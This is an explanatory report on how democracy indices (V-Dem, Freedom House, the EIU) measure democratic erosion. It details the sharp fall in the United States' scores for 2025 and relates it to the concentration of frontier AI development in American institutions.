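# Measured democratic erosion in the democracies that lead AI development, 2016 to 2026

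## Democracy, its erosion, and the countries that build frontier AI

Democratic erosion, or backsliding, is a decline in the institutions that make a government answerable to its citizens. Elected leaders usually cause it, and they do so gradually. Several research projects try to measure it by scoring countries at regular intervals. Most have lowered the United States' score since 2016, with the steepest drop for 2025. Most developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are also based in the United States.

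### What counts as a democracy

The most minimal definition of democracy in wide use comes from Adam Przeworski, a political scientist at New York University, who proposed it about thirty years ago. Gupta's 2024 article *Is U.S. democracy in decline?* quotes his short version, that democracy is "a system in which [sitting] governments lose elections." The definition also requires the losers to hand over power peacefully.

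Elections and their aftermath happen in public, so people who disagree about politics would still record the same answer. But some governments have never lost an election, so nobody can know whether they would accept defeat. Przeworski could not classify Botswana in the 1990s for this reason. It had a free press, free unions and regular elections that no observer disputed, but one party won every time. That party, the Botswana Democratic Party, finally lost in October 2024 after 58 years in office, and the president conceded within days.

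A yes-or-no test also measures partial damage poorly. In January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from certifying his election defeat. Trump still left office two weeks later, so on a literal reading the United States passed the test. Suzanne Mettler, a Cornell political scientist whom Gupta interviewed, thinks the attack violated the core of the definition, because the losing side has to accept the outcome and let the winner govern.

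Most raters therefore use fuller definitions and treat democracy as a matter of degree. An *electoral democracy* holds free and fair multiparty elections and protects the freedoms of speech and association they require. A *liberal democracy* also has the rule of law, individual rights, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a large academic project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, scores countries on both. Its electoral index focuses on voting and the conditions around it, such as press freedom, the right to organize and broad suffrage. Its liberal index also measures how far the government respects individual rights and legal limits between elections.

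Hungary under Viktor Orbán shows how differently these definitions can classify the same country. Hungarians voted out governments in 1994, 1998, 2002 and 2010, and Orbán stepped down after his defeat in 2002, so the country could pass Przeworski's test. Gupta recounts that after returning to office in 2010, Orbán spent years trying to bring the judiciary under the ruling party's control, in part by packing the courts with partisan judges. Elections with rival parties continued throughout, but by 2023 V-Dem's experts placed Hungary far below the standard of a liberal democracy.

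### Erosion, breakdown, level and trend

Scholars do not fully agree on what erosion includes. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Baron, Blair and colleagues, 2024) collects the main definitions. One of the most prominent, from the political scientist Nancy Bermeo, is the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of the political institutions that sustain an existing democracy. Some researchers also include damage to democratic norms. Others speak of backsliding only when a country gets worse in at least two of three areas: the competitiveness of its elections, citizen participation and the accountability of officials.

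There is much more agreement about pace. A military coup can end a democracy in a day, whereas erosion happens piecemeal over years and is usually driven by the executive. In the typical pattern, called *executive aggrandizement*, an elected executive weakens the bodies that are meant to check it. The methods include laws or decrees that shift power away from courts and legislatures, restrictions on the media, and the removal of limits on re-election.

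Researchers disagree about whether hostile rhetoric counts as erosion when it changes no institution, and about whether failed attempts, such as an effort to overturn an election, should count. Both questions apply directly to the United States. A rater who counts failed attempts will score the country lower for 2021 than one who counts only outcomes, even if they agree on every fact.

*Breakdown*, the point at which a country stops being a democracy, is rare, particularly in old and rich democracies. Daniel Treisman of UCLA argued in 2023 that the odds of the United States becoming an autocracy were extremely low, since no democracy in V-Dem's data that had survived for more than 43 years had ever failed. Rachel Beatty Riedl of Cornell accepts that breakdown is very rare but thinks Treisman looked at too narrow an outcome. Gupta describes her team's study of more than 100 episodes of erosion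 since 1990. The team found statistically significant falls in the democracy scores of 38 of 202 countries, and about half of those countries were richer than the level scholars had thought protective. The two findings are compatible, because wealth and age may protect a democracy from breakdown much more than from erosion. However, few democracies have yet reached the age that Treisman's argument relies on.

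V-Dem uses the broader term *autocratization* for any substantial decline on its indices, in a democracy or an autocracy. A country can be autocratizing and still be a democracy, because its level (where it stands in a given year) is separate from its trend (the direction and speed of change over several years). In 2023, for example, V-Dem's liberal democracy score for the United States had been declining for most of a decade but was still level with the British and Canadian scores.

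The level of a country's democracy score is a better guide than its trend to whether citizens can remove their government today, and the trend is weaker evidence of whether they will be able to do so later. Riedl argues that even small dips deserve attention, because it is hard to tell at the time when a slide toward autocracy has begun. But some declines stop, so not every dip is the start of a slide. Annual scores usually describe the year before publication, so a report from spring 2026 covers 2025.

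### Three kinds of measurement

V-Dem asks many outside specialists the same detailed questions, and they answer separately. These *expert coders* grade matters such as election violence or the executive's respect for the constitution on scales from 0 (the worst conduct) to at most 5. V-Dem recruits at least five coders for each indicator in each country. In 2023 it had about 22 experts per country on average, according to Baron and colleagues. The method can cover things that leave no public record, such as self-censorship among journalists. However, the experts do not have to give reasons, so outsiders can see which answers changed but have to guess why.

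Freedom House, a non-profit organization in Washington, has a smaller group of analysts and advisers score each country against a fixed checklist of political rights and civil liberties. The points add up to a total between 0 and 100, which determines whether the country is rated "free," "partly free" or "not free." The Economist Intelligence Unit, the research arm of the Economist Group, also uses a checklist. Readers can see which items a country lost points on, but the scores depend on fewer people's judgment.

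A third approach is to count facts. An *observable indicator* is a measure that informed people would record the same way, such as whether the ruling party lost an election, whether the president faces term limits, or how many journalists are in jail. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng combined such indicators into an index. Their approach depends much less on the rater's mood, but it misses things that are hard to count, such as voter intimidation and the fear of joining a protest.

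The Democratic Erosion Consortium, a partnership of researchers, students and practitioners, counts events instead. By June 2024 its dataset held 5,979 events from 143 countries. This method still requires some judgment, since someone has to decide which events to include and how to categorize them. The tally also gives a successful coup the same weight as one crackdown on a protest.

The way democracy is measured can change how much a country appears to have declined. In Turkey, V-Dem's score fell steeply after 2012, while Little and Meng's index of observable facts hardly changed between 2000 and 2020. To explain the difference, Baron and colleagues examined event data, which showed surges in 2013, when the government violently repressed mass protests, and in 2016, when it responded to a failed coup with a state of emergency and widespread arrests. None of this lifted a term limit or banned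 an opposition party, so it barely affected the index. Baron and colleagues conclude that indicators based on observable facts probably understated Turkey's decline.

By 2020, Brazil's V-Dem score had fallen to its lowest point since 2000, while its score on the observable index had risen to its highest. President Jair Bolsonaro had threatened opponents and institutions, but few of his threats had led to countable actions, and Baron and colleagues suspect that his words swayed V-Dem's experts. That explanation looks less secure since September 2025, when Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election. The experts who took his threats seriously may have detected a real danger.

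### Which democracies count

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 50 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France and the United Kingdom. Notable models are selected manually, using criteria such as state-of-the-art performance and citations, so these figures do not cover every model.

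AI computing power is at least as unevenly distributed. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports from the research group Epoch AI, puts the share of AI compute that has ended up in the United States since 2022 at 72 percent and China's share at about 10 percent, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries combined. Private investment is similarly uneven. According to *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a Federal Reserve note (Haag 2025), cumulative private investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 exceeded $470 billion in the United States, compared with roughly $50 billion in the European Union, $28 billion in Britain, $15 billion in Canada and $6 billion in Japan.

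Seven other democracies have some claim to a place near the frontier, of very uneven strength:

- **United Kingdom.** Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American owner. Epoch AI lists its Gemini models under both countries, while Stanford HAI files DeepMind's research under Google in its tally of organizations. Much of the British claim depends on that choice.
- **France.** Mistral is the leading AI developer in Europe and trains large general-purpose models of its own.
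- **Canada.** Cohere, in Toronto, builds language models for businesses.
- **South Korea.** It had more notable models in 2025 than any democracy except the United States, and LG AI Research alone accounts for four.
- **Japan.** Its investment is small, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that Chinese and Japanese models had come closer to the American ones, and faster, than intelligence agencies had expected.
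- **Israel.** It matters more for research and chip design than for models, although Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims directly at superhuman AI, opened in 2024 with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.
- **Germany.** It has a large research base and no model on Stanford's list for 2025.

India is the obvious omission. It ranks fourth on one of the indices of national AI strength that Haag compares, behind the United States, China and the United Kingdom, but 46th and 71st on two others, and it is not among the leading producers of notable models. V-Dem has also not classed it as a democracy for several years, so it would be a different kind of case.

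How far the seven trail in capability is harder to measure, because few of their models have comparable scores. The best available measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one scale on which only the differences between models are meaningful. Medium 3, released by France's Mistral in May 2025, scored 134.9, and OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, scored 146.8, according to Epoch AI. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 12-point gap amounts to roughly ten months. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed Medium 3's score eight months before Medium 3 came out, which suggests a similar lag.

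When the index began, Epoch AI found that a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling in the length of task a model can complete. By that rule, the twelve-point gap means the French model could handle tasks about a fifth as long as o3 could. However, this is only one model, its score has a wide margin of error, and Mistral has since released others, including Mistral Large 3, which Davies (2025) describes in *Mistral, Europe’s AI champion, releases new, smaller frontier models*.

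China is the closer rival. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Other measures suggest a smaller lead. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the top American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that in July a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI beat leading American models in tests of front-end coding, although that is a single skill.

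This rivalry is why ratings of democracy matter for AI. People in AI policy often argue that the world is safer if democracies lead, because voters, courts and legislatures can restrain what a government does with the technology. That argument depends on the leading democracy staying democratic. Because the United States has most of the compute and no other democracy could soon take its place, the argument depends largely on American institutions.

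## V-Dem: how expert answers become a score, and the American score since 2016

On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI), which runs from 0 to 1, the United States scored 0.85 before Donald Trump's first term and 0.57 in 2025. A statistical model reconciles the expert coders' answers to dozens of questions, and a few formulas then combine the results into one score. Choices at each step affect what the American decline means.

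### One question and its coders

Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, illustrate the method with a question about election violence. It asks whether a national election was free of violence by anyone other than the government, the ruling party or their agents. The campaign, election day and the aftermath all count. The coder chooses one of five answers, which in shortened form are:

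- **0:** widespread violence, with many deaths or refugees
- **1:** significant violence, but only for part of the period or in limited areas; a few people may have died
- **2:** limited outbursts for a day or two in a small part of the country, with fairly few people hurt
- **3:** a few isolated acts, with no deaths and very few injuries
- **4:** no election violence between civilians

The attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 shows how much judgment this requires, because well-informed coders could agree on the facts and still give different answers. The attack lasted an afternoon and took place at one site, which fits answer 2, but people died, which fits answer 1. A coder might also decide that the rioters were acting as the president's agents, in which case the violence belongs under a separate question about government intimidation.

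Over all its rounds, V-Dem has consulted an average of 38 experts per country, but they answer only the surveys in their own fields, such as the judiciary or the media. In the latest round, it recruited an average of 5.1 experts per survey in each country, so a score for judicial independence may depend on about five people.

At least three of the five coders should be nationals or permanent residents of the country. V-Dem turns down people with close ties to a political party, senior officials or a politically affiliated think tank. It keeps the coders' names secret, partly for their safety and partly because some governments would like to influence the ratings. The coders rate their confidence in each answer on a scale from 1 to 100.

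### The measurement model

A simple average of the five answers would assume that every coder means the same thing by "somewhat." V-Dem instead uses an *ordinal item response model*, a technique from educational testing. The model assumes that each country has a true position, *z*, on a continuous scale, which in this example runs from endemic election violence to none. A coder perceives that position with some error and compares it with personal cut-off points, called *thresholds*, to choose an answer. In the standard form of the model, the probability that a coder gives answer *k* is:

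P(answer = k) = Φ(β(τₖ − z)) − Φ(β(τₖ₋₁ − z))

Here τₖ is the coder's threshold between answer *k* and the next one up. β is the coder's reliability, and a higher β means less error. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance from a threshold into a probability. The lowest and highest answers have a threshold on only one side.

Suppose a country's true position is 1.0. A lenient coder moves from answer 2 to answer 3 at 0.8, and a strict coder does so at 1.2. If both have a reliability of 1, the lenient coder has a 58 percent chance of answering 3 or 4, and the strict coder has a 42 percent chance. With a reliability of 3, the chances become 73 and 27 percent. Reliable coders follow their own thresholds closely, so when they disagree, it is probably because their standards differ.

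The model estimates the positions, thresholds and reliabilities together, from the pattern of agreement and disagreement among coders. If one coder consistently answers a step below the others, the model estimates stricter thresholds for that coder and corrects for them. If a coder's answers have little correlation with anyone else's, it estimates a low reliability and gives those answers less weight.

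This works well within a country but not between countries, because all five coders of one country might be strict. V-Dem therefore has several hundred *bridge coders*, who score more than one country, though Coppedge and colleagues acknowledge that bridge coding alone does not fully solve the problem. V-Dem also asks coders to rate *vignettes*, short descriptions of invented cases. Everyone who rates a vignette has the same information, so consistent differences in the answers reveal differences in standards. Coppedge and colleagues also tested whether coders' personal characteristics predict their ratings. Only country of origin did so consistently, and domestic experts were harsher.

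The model gives each coder one set of thresholds for all years, so if most of a country's coders became stricter at the same time, it would record this as a real decline. The dispute over bias in expert ratings centers on this possibility. V-Dem looks for coders whose scores jump across the board in the latest year, but it examines only the most extreme cases, typically less than 1 percent of active coders, and compares them with their colleagues. Over ten years it has discarded the ratings of fewer than a dozen people out of about 5,000. The check can catch careless coders, but it would probably miss a shift shared by most of a country's coders.

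### From indicators to the index

The model turns the answers to each question into an *indicator*, with a best estimate and a margin of error. V-Dem then combines related indicators into sub-indices by factor analysis, which estimates what the indicators have in common and gives more weight to those that correlate most strongly with it.

The election violence question is one of eight expert-coded indicators in the clean elections sub-index. V-Dem (2026) reports how much of each indicator's variation is not shared with the rest of the group. For election violence the figure is 64 percent, the highest of the eight, so this question has the least influence on the sub-index. For the broader question of whether the election was free and fair, the figure is 30 percent.

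Five sub-indices make up the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI). They cover elected officials (O), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S) and freedom of expression (X), which includes the media:

EDI = ½ (O × C × A × S × X) + ½ (O/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4)

The first half multiplies the sub-indices, so a zero on any one of them makes the whole half zero. The second half adds them, so a strong score on one can make up for a weak score on another. V-Dem uses both because there is a good argument for each. Universal suffrage is worth little if an election is rigged, and only multiplication reflects that. But Switzerland before 1971, when women could not vote in federal elections, was less undemocratic than Italy under Mussolini. Swiss women could still organize, protest and read a free press, and Switzerland gets credit for those freedoms only when the sub-indices are added.

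Coppedge and colleagues report that scores from several other ways of weighting the parts correlate with the official scores at 0.94 to 0.99. These correlations suggest that the ranking of countries across two centuries depends little on the weighting, but they do not show that every formula would give the same drop for one country in one year.

The LDI combines the EDI, written E below, with a liberal component, L:

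LDI = 0.25 E^1.585 + 0.25 L + 0.5 (E^1.585 × L)

The liberal component is the plain average of three sub-indices: legislative constraints on the executive, judicial constraints on the executive, and equality before the law and individual liberty. V-Dem chose the exponent of 1.585 so that a country with an EDI of 0.5, roughly the minimum for an electoral democracy, and a perfect liberal component would have an LDI of exactly 0.5.

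Because the last term multiplies the two parts, losing checks on the executive lowers the LDI more in a strong electoral democracy than in a weak one. If the liberal component falls by 0.15, the LDI falls by about 0.09 in a country with an EDI of 0.84 and by about 0.06 in a country with an EDI of 0.5. This affects comparisons between the American decline and declines in countries that started lower.

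### The American score from 2016 to 2024

V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year, so scores from older reports do not fit onto the current series. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give the following American scores from the latest version, together with the 2024 score that V-Dem's principal investigators report in the same volume:

| Period covered | LDI |
|---|---|
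| Before Trump's first term | 0.85 |
| End of Trump's first term | 0.73 |
| 2023 | 0.79 |
| 2024 | 0.75 |
| 2025 | 0.57 |

Part of the first-term decline came from worse scores for election violence, intimidation by the government, voting irregularities and the autonomy of election authorities. Nord and colleagues link these lower scores to Trump's unfounded claims of fraud after the 2020 election, the pressure on officials to "find" votes or refuse to certify results, and the attack on the Capitol.

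By 2023, under President Joe Biden, the score had regained half of what it had lost. The way V-Dem handles elections probably slowed the recovery. Coders score each election as of its date, and those scores stand until the next election, so the election indicators for 2021, Biden's first year in office, still reflected the 2020 election.

The score fell again in 2024, by 0.04, while Biden was still president. Nord and colleagues think the likely cause was what happened to the press during the campaign. Trump threatened to have broadcasters' licenses canceled over coverage he considered unfair. Jeff Bezos, the owner of *The Washington Post*, stopped the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent.

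The formulas support this explanation. The published scores imply that freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to about 0.89 in 2024, enough to account for most of the dip. V-Dem's concept of democracy is broad enough that a candidate's threats and a private owner's decision can lower a country's score before the government does anything, because some of the questions are about bias and self-censorship in the media.

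### The drop in 2025

In 2025 the LDI fell 24 percent, from 0.75 to 0.57, and the country's rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179. The EDI fell less, from 0.84 to 0.74. In a statement accompanying the data, V-Dem's steering committee gave 68 percent credible intervals of 0.51 to 0.62 for the LDI and 0.69 to 0.79 for the EDI. A 68 percent interval is narrower than the 95 percent interval common in other fields, and there is about a one-in-three chance that the true value is outside it. Even so, the whole LDI interval for 2025 is well below the best estimate for 2024, so random disagreement among coders is unlikely to explain the drop.

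A drop this large is also historically rare. V-Dem has LDI scores for 25,464 country-years since 1789, and only 36 of them show a larger one-year fall. The largest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded. On the EDI, 163 country-years had a larger drop than the American one.

These counts somewhat exaggerate how unusual the American case is. A country can fall by 0.18 only if it starts at 0.18 or higher, and many past governments scored lower than that. A fairer comparison would exclude years in which a country started below 0.18. Comparing the United States only with its own past avoids this problem. Its 2025 drop is by far the largest since 1789 and returned its score to about the 1965 level.

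Nord and colleagues also report that a decline similar in size to the American one took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary, eight under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia, and about a decade under both Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey. The difference in speed is too large for the formula alone to explain, although the multiplied term makes equal damage lower the score more in a country that starts high.

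The report's language is more controversial than its American numbers. In a commentary in the same volume, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticize the report for "inflated language," for paying too little attention to uncertainty, and for overstating the global decline. They point out that only four of 179 countries had a statistically significant change in their LDI between 2024 and 2025. But they have high confidence in the underlying data and call the American fall "the big story" of the year.

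### Which parts of the score fell

The published indices make it possible to work out how much each part contributed. For 2024, an EDI of 0.84 raised to the power 1.585 is 0.759. The LDI can then equal 0.75 only if the liberal component was about 0.89:

0.25 × 0.759 + 0.25 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.759 × 0.89 = 0.75

The same calculation for 2025 gives a liberal component of 0.74. V-Dem's published figure is 0.75, a difference that rounding can explain.

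The LDI would have dropped to about 0.65 if only the EDI had fallen, and to about 0.66 if only the liberal component had fallen, so each accounts for roughly half of the decline.

It may seem strange that half the decline came through an index of *electoral* democracy in a year when the election scores did not move. The reason is that the EDI also covers the freedoms that elections depend on. Nord and colleagues report these changes:

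| Sub-index | Belongs to | Earlier score | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression | EDI | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Freedom of association | EDI | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 |
| Clean elections | EDI | set by the 2024 election | no change |
| Suffrage and elected officials | EDI | the same for 50 years | no change |
| Legislative constraints | Liberal component | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints | Liberal component | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 |
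| Equality before the law and individual liberty | Liberal component | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |

If suffrage and elected officials both have the maximum score of 1, the formulas imply that freedom of expression accounts for a little over two-fifths of the LDI's fall from 2024 to 2025, and legislative constraints for more than a quarter. The principal investigators don't give shares, but they similarly attribute the fall mostly to less media freedom and to Congress's failure to hold the executive accountable.

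Nord and colleagues also list events that they think explain each decline. These lists are their interpretation, since coders need not give reasons. A few of the events, including two fatal shootings by immigration officers in Minnesota, happened in early 2026, after the year the score covers.

**Freedom of expression.** All eight indicators in this sub-index fell substantially, bringing it to its lowest score since the end of the Second World War. The sharpest falls were in government censorship efforts, harassment of journalists and the media's willingness to criticize the government. The White House began to decide which reporters could cover the president. Trump sued *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* over their reporting, and the Defense Department required journalists to publish only authorized information. V-Dem links the fall in academic and cultural freedom to the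 administration's use of federal funding and accreditation to make universities end diversity programs and restrict pro-Palestinian activities.

The legislative constraints sub-index fell 29 percent to its lowest level in over 100 years. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. The administration also canceled or redirected money that Congress had approved, even though the Constitution gives Congress control of spending.

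On V-Dem's scale from 0 to 4, the indicator for whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. The "executive oversight" indicator fell further, from 3.2 to 1.4. Nord and colleagues describe both as measures of oversight by Congress, but V-Dem's steering committee describes the second as oversight by bodies *other than* the legislature. If the committee is right, the best explanation for the larger fall is that Trump fired independent inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside the government, at 17 or more agencies. Nord and colleagues mention the firings under a different heading, but the firings would then account for part of what looks like weakness in Congress.

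The score for **judicial constraints** fell much less, though still to its lowest since 1900. Three of its five indicators fell substantially: compliance with the courts in general, compliance with the Supreme Court, and the Supreme Court's independence. Nord and colleagues cite the administration's refusal to follow some court orders, its misconduct complaints against judges, and Trump's pardons for about 1,500 people over the Capitol attack.

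The other two indicators, the independence of lower courts and the executive's respect for the constitution, did not change significantly. The lack of change in respect for the constitution is surprising, given how much of the report is about executive overreach. There is evidence of lower courts acting independently. Four federal judges ruled that Trump's executive orders against law firms that had represented his opponents violated the firms' constitutional rights.

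**Equality before the law and individual liberty.** The largest declines were in freedom from torture and freedom from political killings. V-Dem cites the use of troops in response to protests, a deportation campaign that led to thousands of legal cases over due process, and at least 32 deaths in immigration custody in 2025. It also cites the loss of about 70 percent of the lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. Access to justice, the impartiality of public administration and the predictability of law enforcement also fell. Property rights, freedom of movement and freedom from forced labor did not change significantly.

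The freedom of association sub-index barely moved, because parties and civic groups could still form and operate. Only the indicator for repression of civil society fell substantially, after White House threats to "go after" left-leaning groups and a government takeover of the US Institute of Peace. In October 2025, about seven million people joined some 2,700 "No Kings" protests against the president, which suggests that Americans had not generally lost the freedom to organize.

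### Why the United States lost the liberal democracy label

V-Dem also sorts countries into four classes: closed autocracy, electoral autocracy, electoral democracy and liberal democracy. In 2025 the United States dropped to electoral democracy after more than 50 years as a liberal democracy. V-Dem assigns these classes by a separate set of rules and does not list the LDI among the inputs, so a country can lose the liberal democracy label without its LDI falling below a set threshold.

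The rules come from the Regimes of the World scheme, which Anna Lührmann and colleagues published in 2018. An electoral democracy needs an EDI above 0.5 and scores above 2 out of 4 on two questions, whether its elections are free and fair and whether they are multiparty. A liberal democracy must meet those conditions and four more:

- a liberal component above 0.8
- a score above 3 out of 4 for transparent laws and predictable enforcement
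- a score above 3 out of 4 for men's access to justice
- a score above 3 out of 4 for women's access to justice

The United States failed the first of these four conditions because its liberal component fell to 0.75. It may have failed others, since its scores for predictable enforcement and access to justice also fell. Its EDI of 0.74 is still far above the minimum for an electoral democracy.

The fall in the liberal component from about 0.89 to 0.75 is more certain, and more informative, than the resulting change of class. V-Dem gives the component a standard deviation of 0.06, so the threshold of 0.8 is less than one standard deviation above the American score. If the errors are roughly normal, there is about a one-in-five chance that the true value is still above the threshold. The four principal investigators call such cut-offs arbitrary, because countries on either side may be very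 similar.

V-Dem describes the United States as "autocratizing" under another rule, based on the change in a country's EDI rather than its level. V-Dem generally applies the term when the EDI has fallen by at least 0.1 over an episode of decline, and it treats changes of less than 0.05 as noise. It dates the start of the American episode to 2024. The American EDI fell by about 0.1 in 2025 alone, so the country qualifies.

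### The election scores still describe 2024

Coders answer the election questions only in years with a national election. This rule covers nearly everything in the clean elections sub-index, including the question about election violence. The American scores on these questions for 2025 therefore still reflect the election of November 2024, which Nord and colleagues call free and fair. V-Dem's steering committee notes that the rule limits how far the American score could fall in 2025.

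The clean elections score for 2025 does not reflect several events from that year that could affect later scores. In March 2025 Trump signed an executive order that required proof of citizenship to register to vote and restricted voting by mail. Courts have blocked many of its provisions. The Justice Department asked nearly every state for its voter rolls and other election records, and sued the 24 that refused. About 40 percent of election officials have left their jobs since the 2020 election, and some of them have faced harassment.

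The formulas allow a rough estimate of how much the missing information could matter. On the same assumption about suffrage and elected officials, the American clean elections score is about 0.90. If coders lowered it to 0.70 after the 2026 midterms and nothing else changed, the EDI would fall to 0.65 and the LDI to about 0.50. A well-run election that earned a perfect score would raise the LDI only to about 0.61, because most of the 2025 decline was in freedom of expression and checks on the executive, which coders reassess every year.

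V-Dem usually releases new data in March. The 2027 release should be the first to include a national election held during Trump's second term.

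## Freedom House, the Economist Intelligence Unit and other analyst-scored ratings

Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) also lowered the American score for 2025, but by much less than V-Dem did. Freedom House moved the United States from 84 to 81 out of 100, and the EIU moved it from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10. Pew Research Center (2026) compared these two ratings with V-Dem's and found that all three had fallen over the past decade, with notable declines in 2025. Freedom House and the EIU add up their analysts' points without using a statistical model.

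### How Freedom House scores a country

Freedom House asks 25 questions about each country and awards 0 to 4 points for each. Ten questions about political rights are worth up to 40 points, and fifteen about civil liberties are worth up to 60. (An extra question can subtract points from a government that is deliberately changing a territory's ethnic makeup.) The American points for 2025 divide as follows:

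| Group of questions | Number | American score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral process | 3 | 11 of 12 |
| Political pluralism and participation | 4 | 14 of 16 |
| Functioning of government | 3 | 7 of 12 |
| *Political rights, total* | 10 | 32 of 40 |
| Freedom of expression and belief | 4 | 13 of 16 |
| Associational and organizational rights | 3 | 11 of 12 |
| Rule of law | 4 | 11 of 16 |
| Personal autonomy and individual rights | 4 | 14 of 16 |
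| *Civil liberties, total* | 15 | 49 of 60 |

Each question comes with a list of narrower ones. To score media freedom, for example, an analyst considers censorship, libel laws, attacks on journalists, and whether private owners skew coverage to suit their interests. Analysts can skip narrower questions that don't apply, and no formula combines the rest, so a score of 3 for media freedom is the analyst's overall judgment.

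A Freedom House analyst drafts a report, proposes scores and defends them at a regional review meeting attended by staff and outside advisers. The organization used 134 analysts and 28 advisers for its latest edition, which covers 195 countries and 13 territories (Freedom House, 2026). It describes the final scores as a consensus, although its staff make the final decisions.

A Freedom House analyst starts from last year's score and normally changes it only if an event during the year justifies it, such as a crackdown on the media or a country's first free election. Analysts occasionally record a gradual change with no single event behind it. The rule keeps scores stable and gives every change a published reason. But a country can get slightly worse for several years before it loses a point, and an old mistake can go uncorrected for a long time. Unlike V-Dem, Freedom House does not revise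 past scores, according to *Freedom in the World 2016* (2016).

Freedom House counts every point the same in its 100-point total, but it gives political rights and civil liberties equal weight when it assigns the labels "free," "partly free" and "not free." A point of political rights therefore counts one and a half times as much toward the label as a point of civil liberties. The United States is still "free" by a wide margin.

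### The American decline from 94 to 81

Freedom House recorded some American decline before Donald Trump took office. Pew Research Center's *Democracy indicators show a decline in America's standing in recent years* lists the country's Freedom House score as 94 from 2007 to 2010 and 90 by 2015. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index barely moved in those years. The Freedom House score then fell to 83 by 2020, the last full year of Trump's first term, and had recovered only to 84 by 2024.

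The United States scored 81 out of 100 for 2025, its lowest score since Freedom House began publishing scores on that scale in 2002, according to *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). Of the 88 countries rated "free", only Bulgaria lost as many points that year.

Freedom House's score for the United States has fallen 12 points over twenty years, from 93 in 2005 to 81. Hungary also started at 93 and has fallen to 65, which makes it "partly free." India fell from 76 to 62 and South Africa from 88 to 81. The European Union average fell from 94 to 90, so the American score has gone from one point below it to nine points below.

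### The three questions that lost a point in 2025

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives a reason for each of the three lost points, two in political rights and one in civil liberties.

The first drop, from 3 to 2, was in the score for whether elected officials determine government policy. Freedom House blames both Congress and the president. Disputes over spending and health care led to a 43-day government shutdown, the longest in American history, and the Speaker kept the House of Representatives out of session for 54 days. Trump claimed emergency powers and withheld money that Congress had approved. In August he used a "pocket rescission," asking Congress to cancel funds so late in the budget year that they would expire before it had to act. No president had done this for about 50 years. The Supreme Court let it go ahead without ruling on whether it was legal.

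This question combines two different problems. Gridlock in Congress, which has persisted under presidents of both parties, can make government ineffective without making it less accountable. A president taking over Congress's control of spending is a clear case of executive aggrandizement. The lost point covers both problems, so the score does not show how much each contributed.

The score for safeguards against corruption also fell from 3 to 2. Trump removed the head of the Office of Government Ethics, and the Justice Department cut its political corruption unit from 36 career lawyers to two. The president's family reportedly made nearly $1 billion from cryptocurrency ventures in 2025. In May, an investment firm controlled by the United Arab Emirates agreed to use a digital currency for a $2 billion transaction. The currency came from a company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle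 East envoy. Weeks later, the administration scrapped a rule limiting sales of advanced computer chips used for AI and agreed to give the Emirates access to them. Freedom House lists the episode among the apparent conflicts of interest but does not say that the transaction caused the decisions on chips.

The third loss was in the score for freedom to express personal views without fear of surveillance or retribution, which fell from 4 to 3. The government reportedly revoked hundreds of visas, some of them over nonviolent speech about subjects such as the war in Gaza. Federal agencies also reportedly used large numbers of administrative subpoenas, which do not need a judge's approval, to identify protesters and social media users who opposed immigration enforcement. In a few cases, the authorities arrested or questioned American citizens over their comments.

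Freedom House cites "multiyear" trends in explaining two of the three losses, those for policymaking and personal expression. Part of the decline recorded for 2025 therefore happened earlier, and the scores are a poor guide to the exact year of a decline.

### Deterioration that did not change the score

The report on the United States also describes serious problems under questions whose scores did not change. Media freedom stayed at 3, although assaults on journalists rose from fewer than 90 in 2024 to 188 in 2025 and the country's main communications regulator threatened broadcasters' licenses. Arrests of journalists fell from about 50 to 35. Judicial independence also stayed at 3, although a media investigation found that the administration had defied or resisted court oversight in more than a third of the cases it lost.

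The scores for academic freedom and due process did not change either. Each question has only five possible scores, so one point is a large step, and an analyst may reasonably decide that a bad year does not justify it. The total therefore leaves out much of the deterioration that Freedom House describes in the text.

Freedom House's analysts, unlike V-Dem's coders, can rescore electoral laws and their administration every year, but they left the US score at 3 for 2025. That year, Texas, Missouri and North Carolina redrew their congressional districts at Trump's request, in the hope of gaining about seven Republican seats, and California responded with a map expected to add five Democratic ones. Trump also dismissed a Democratic member of the Federal Election Commission, and after two Republican members resigned, the commission had too few members to do much of its work. Freedom House noted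 that the effect of the new maps was still speculative. Waiting is reasonable, but it means the 2025 score contains little information about how fair the next election would be.

### Unidentified raters and consensus

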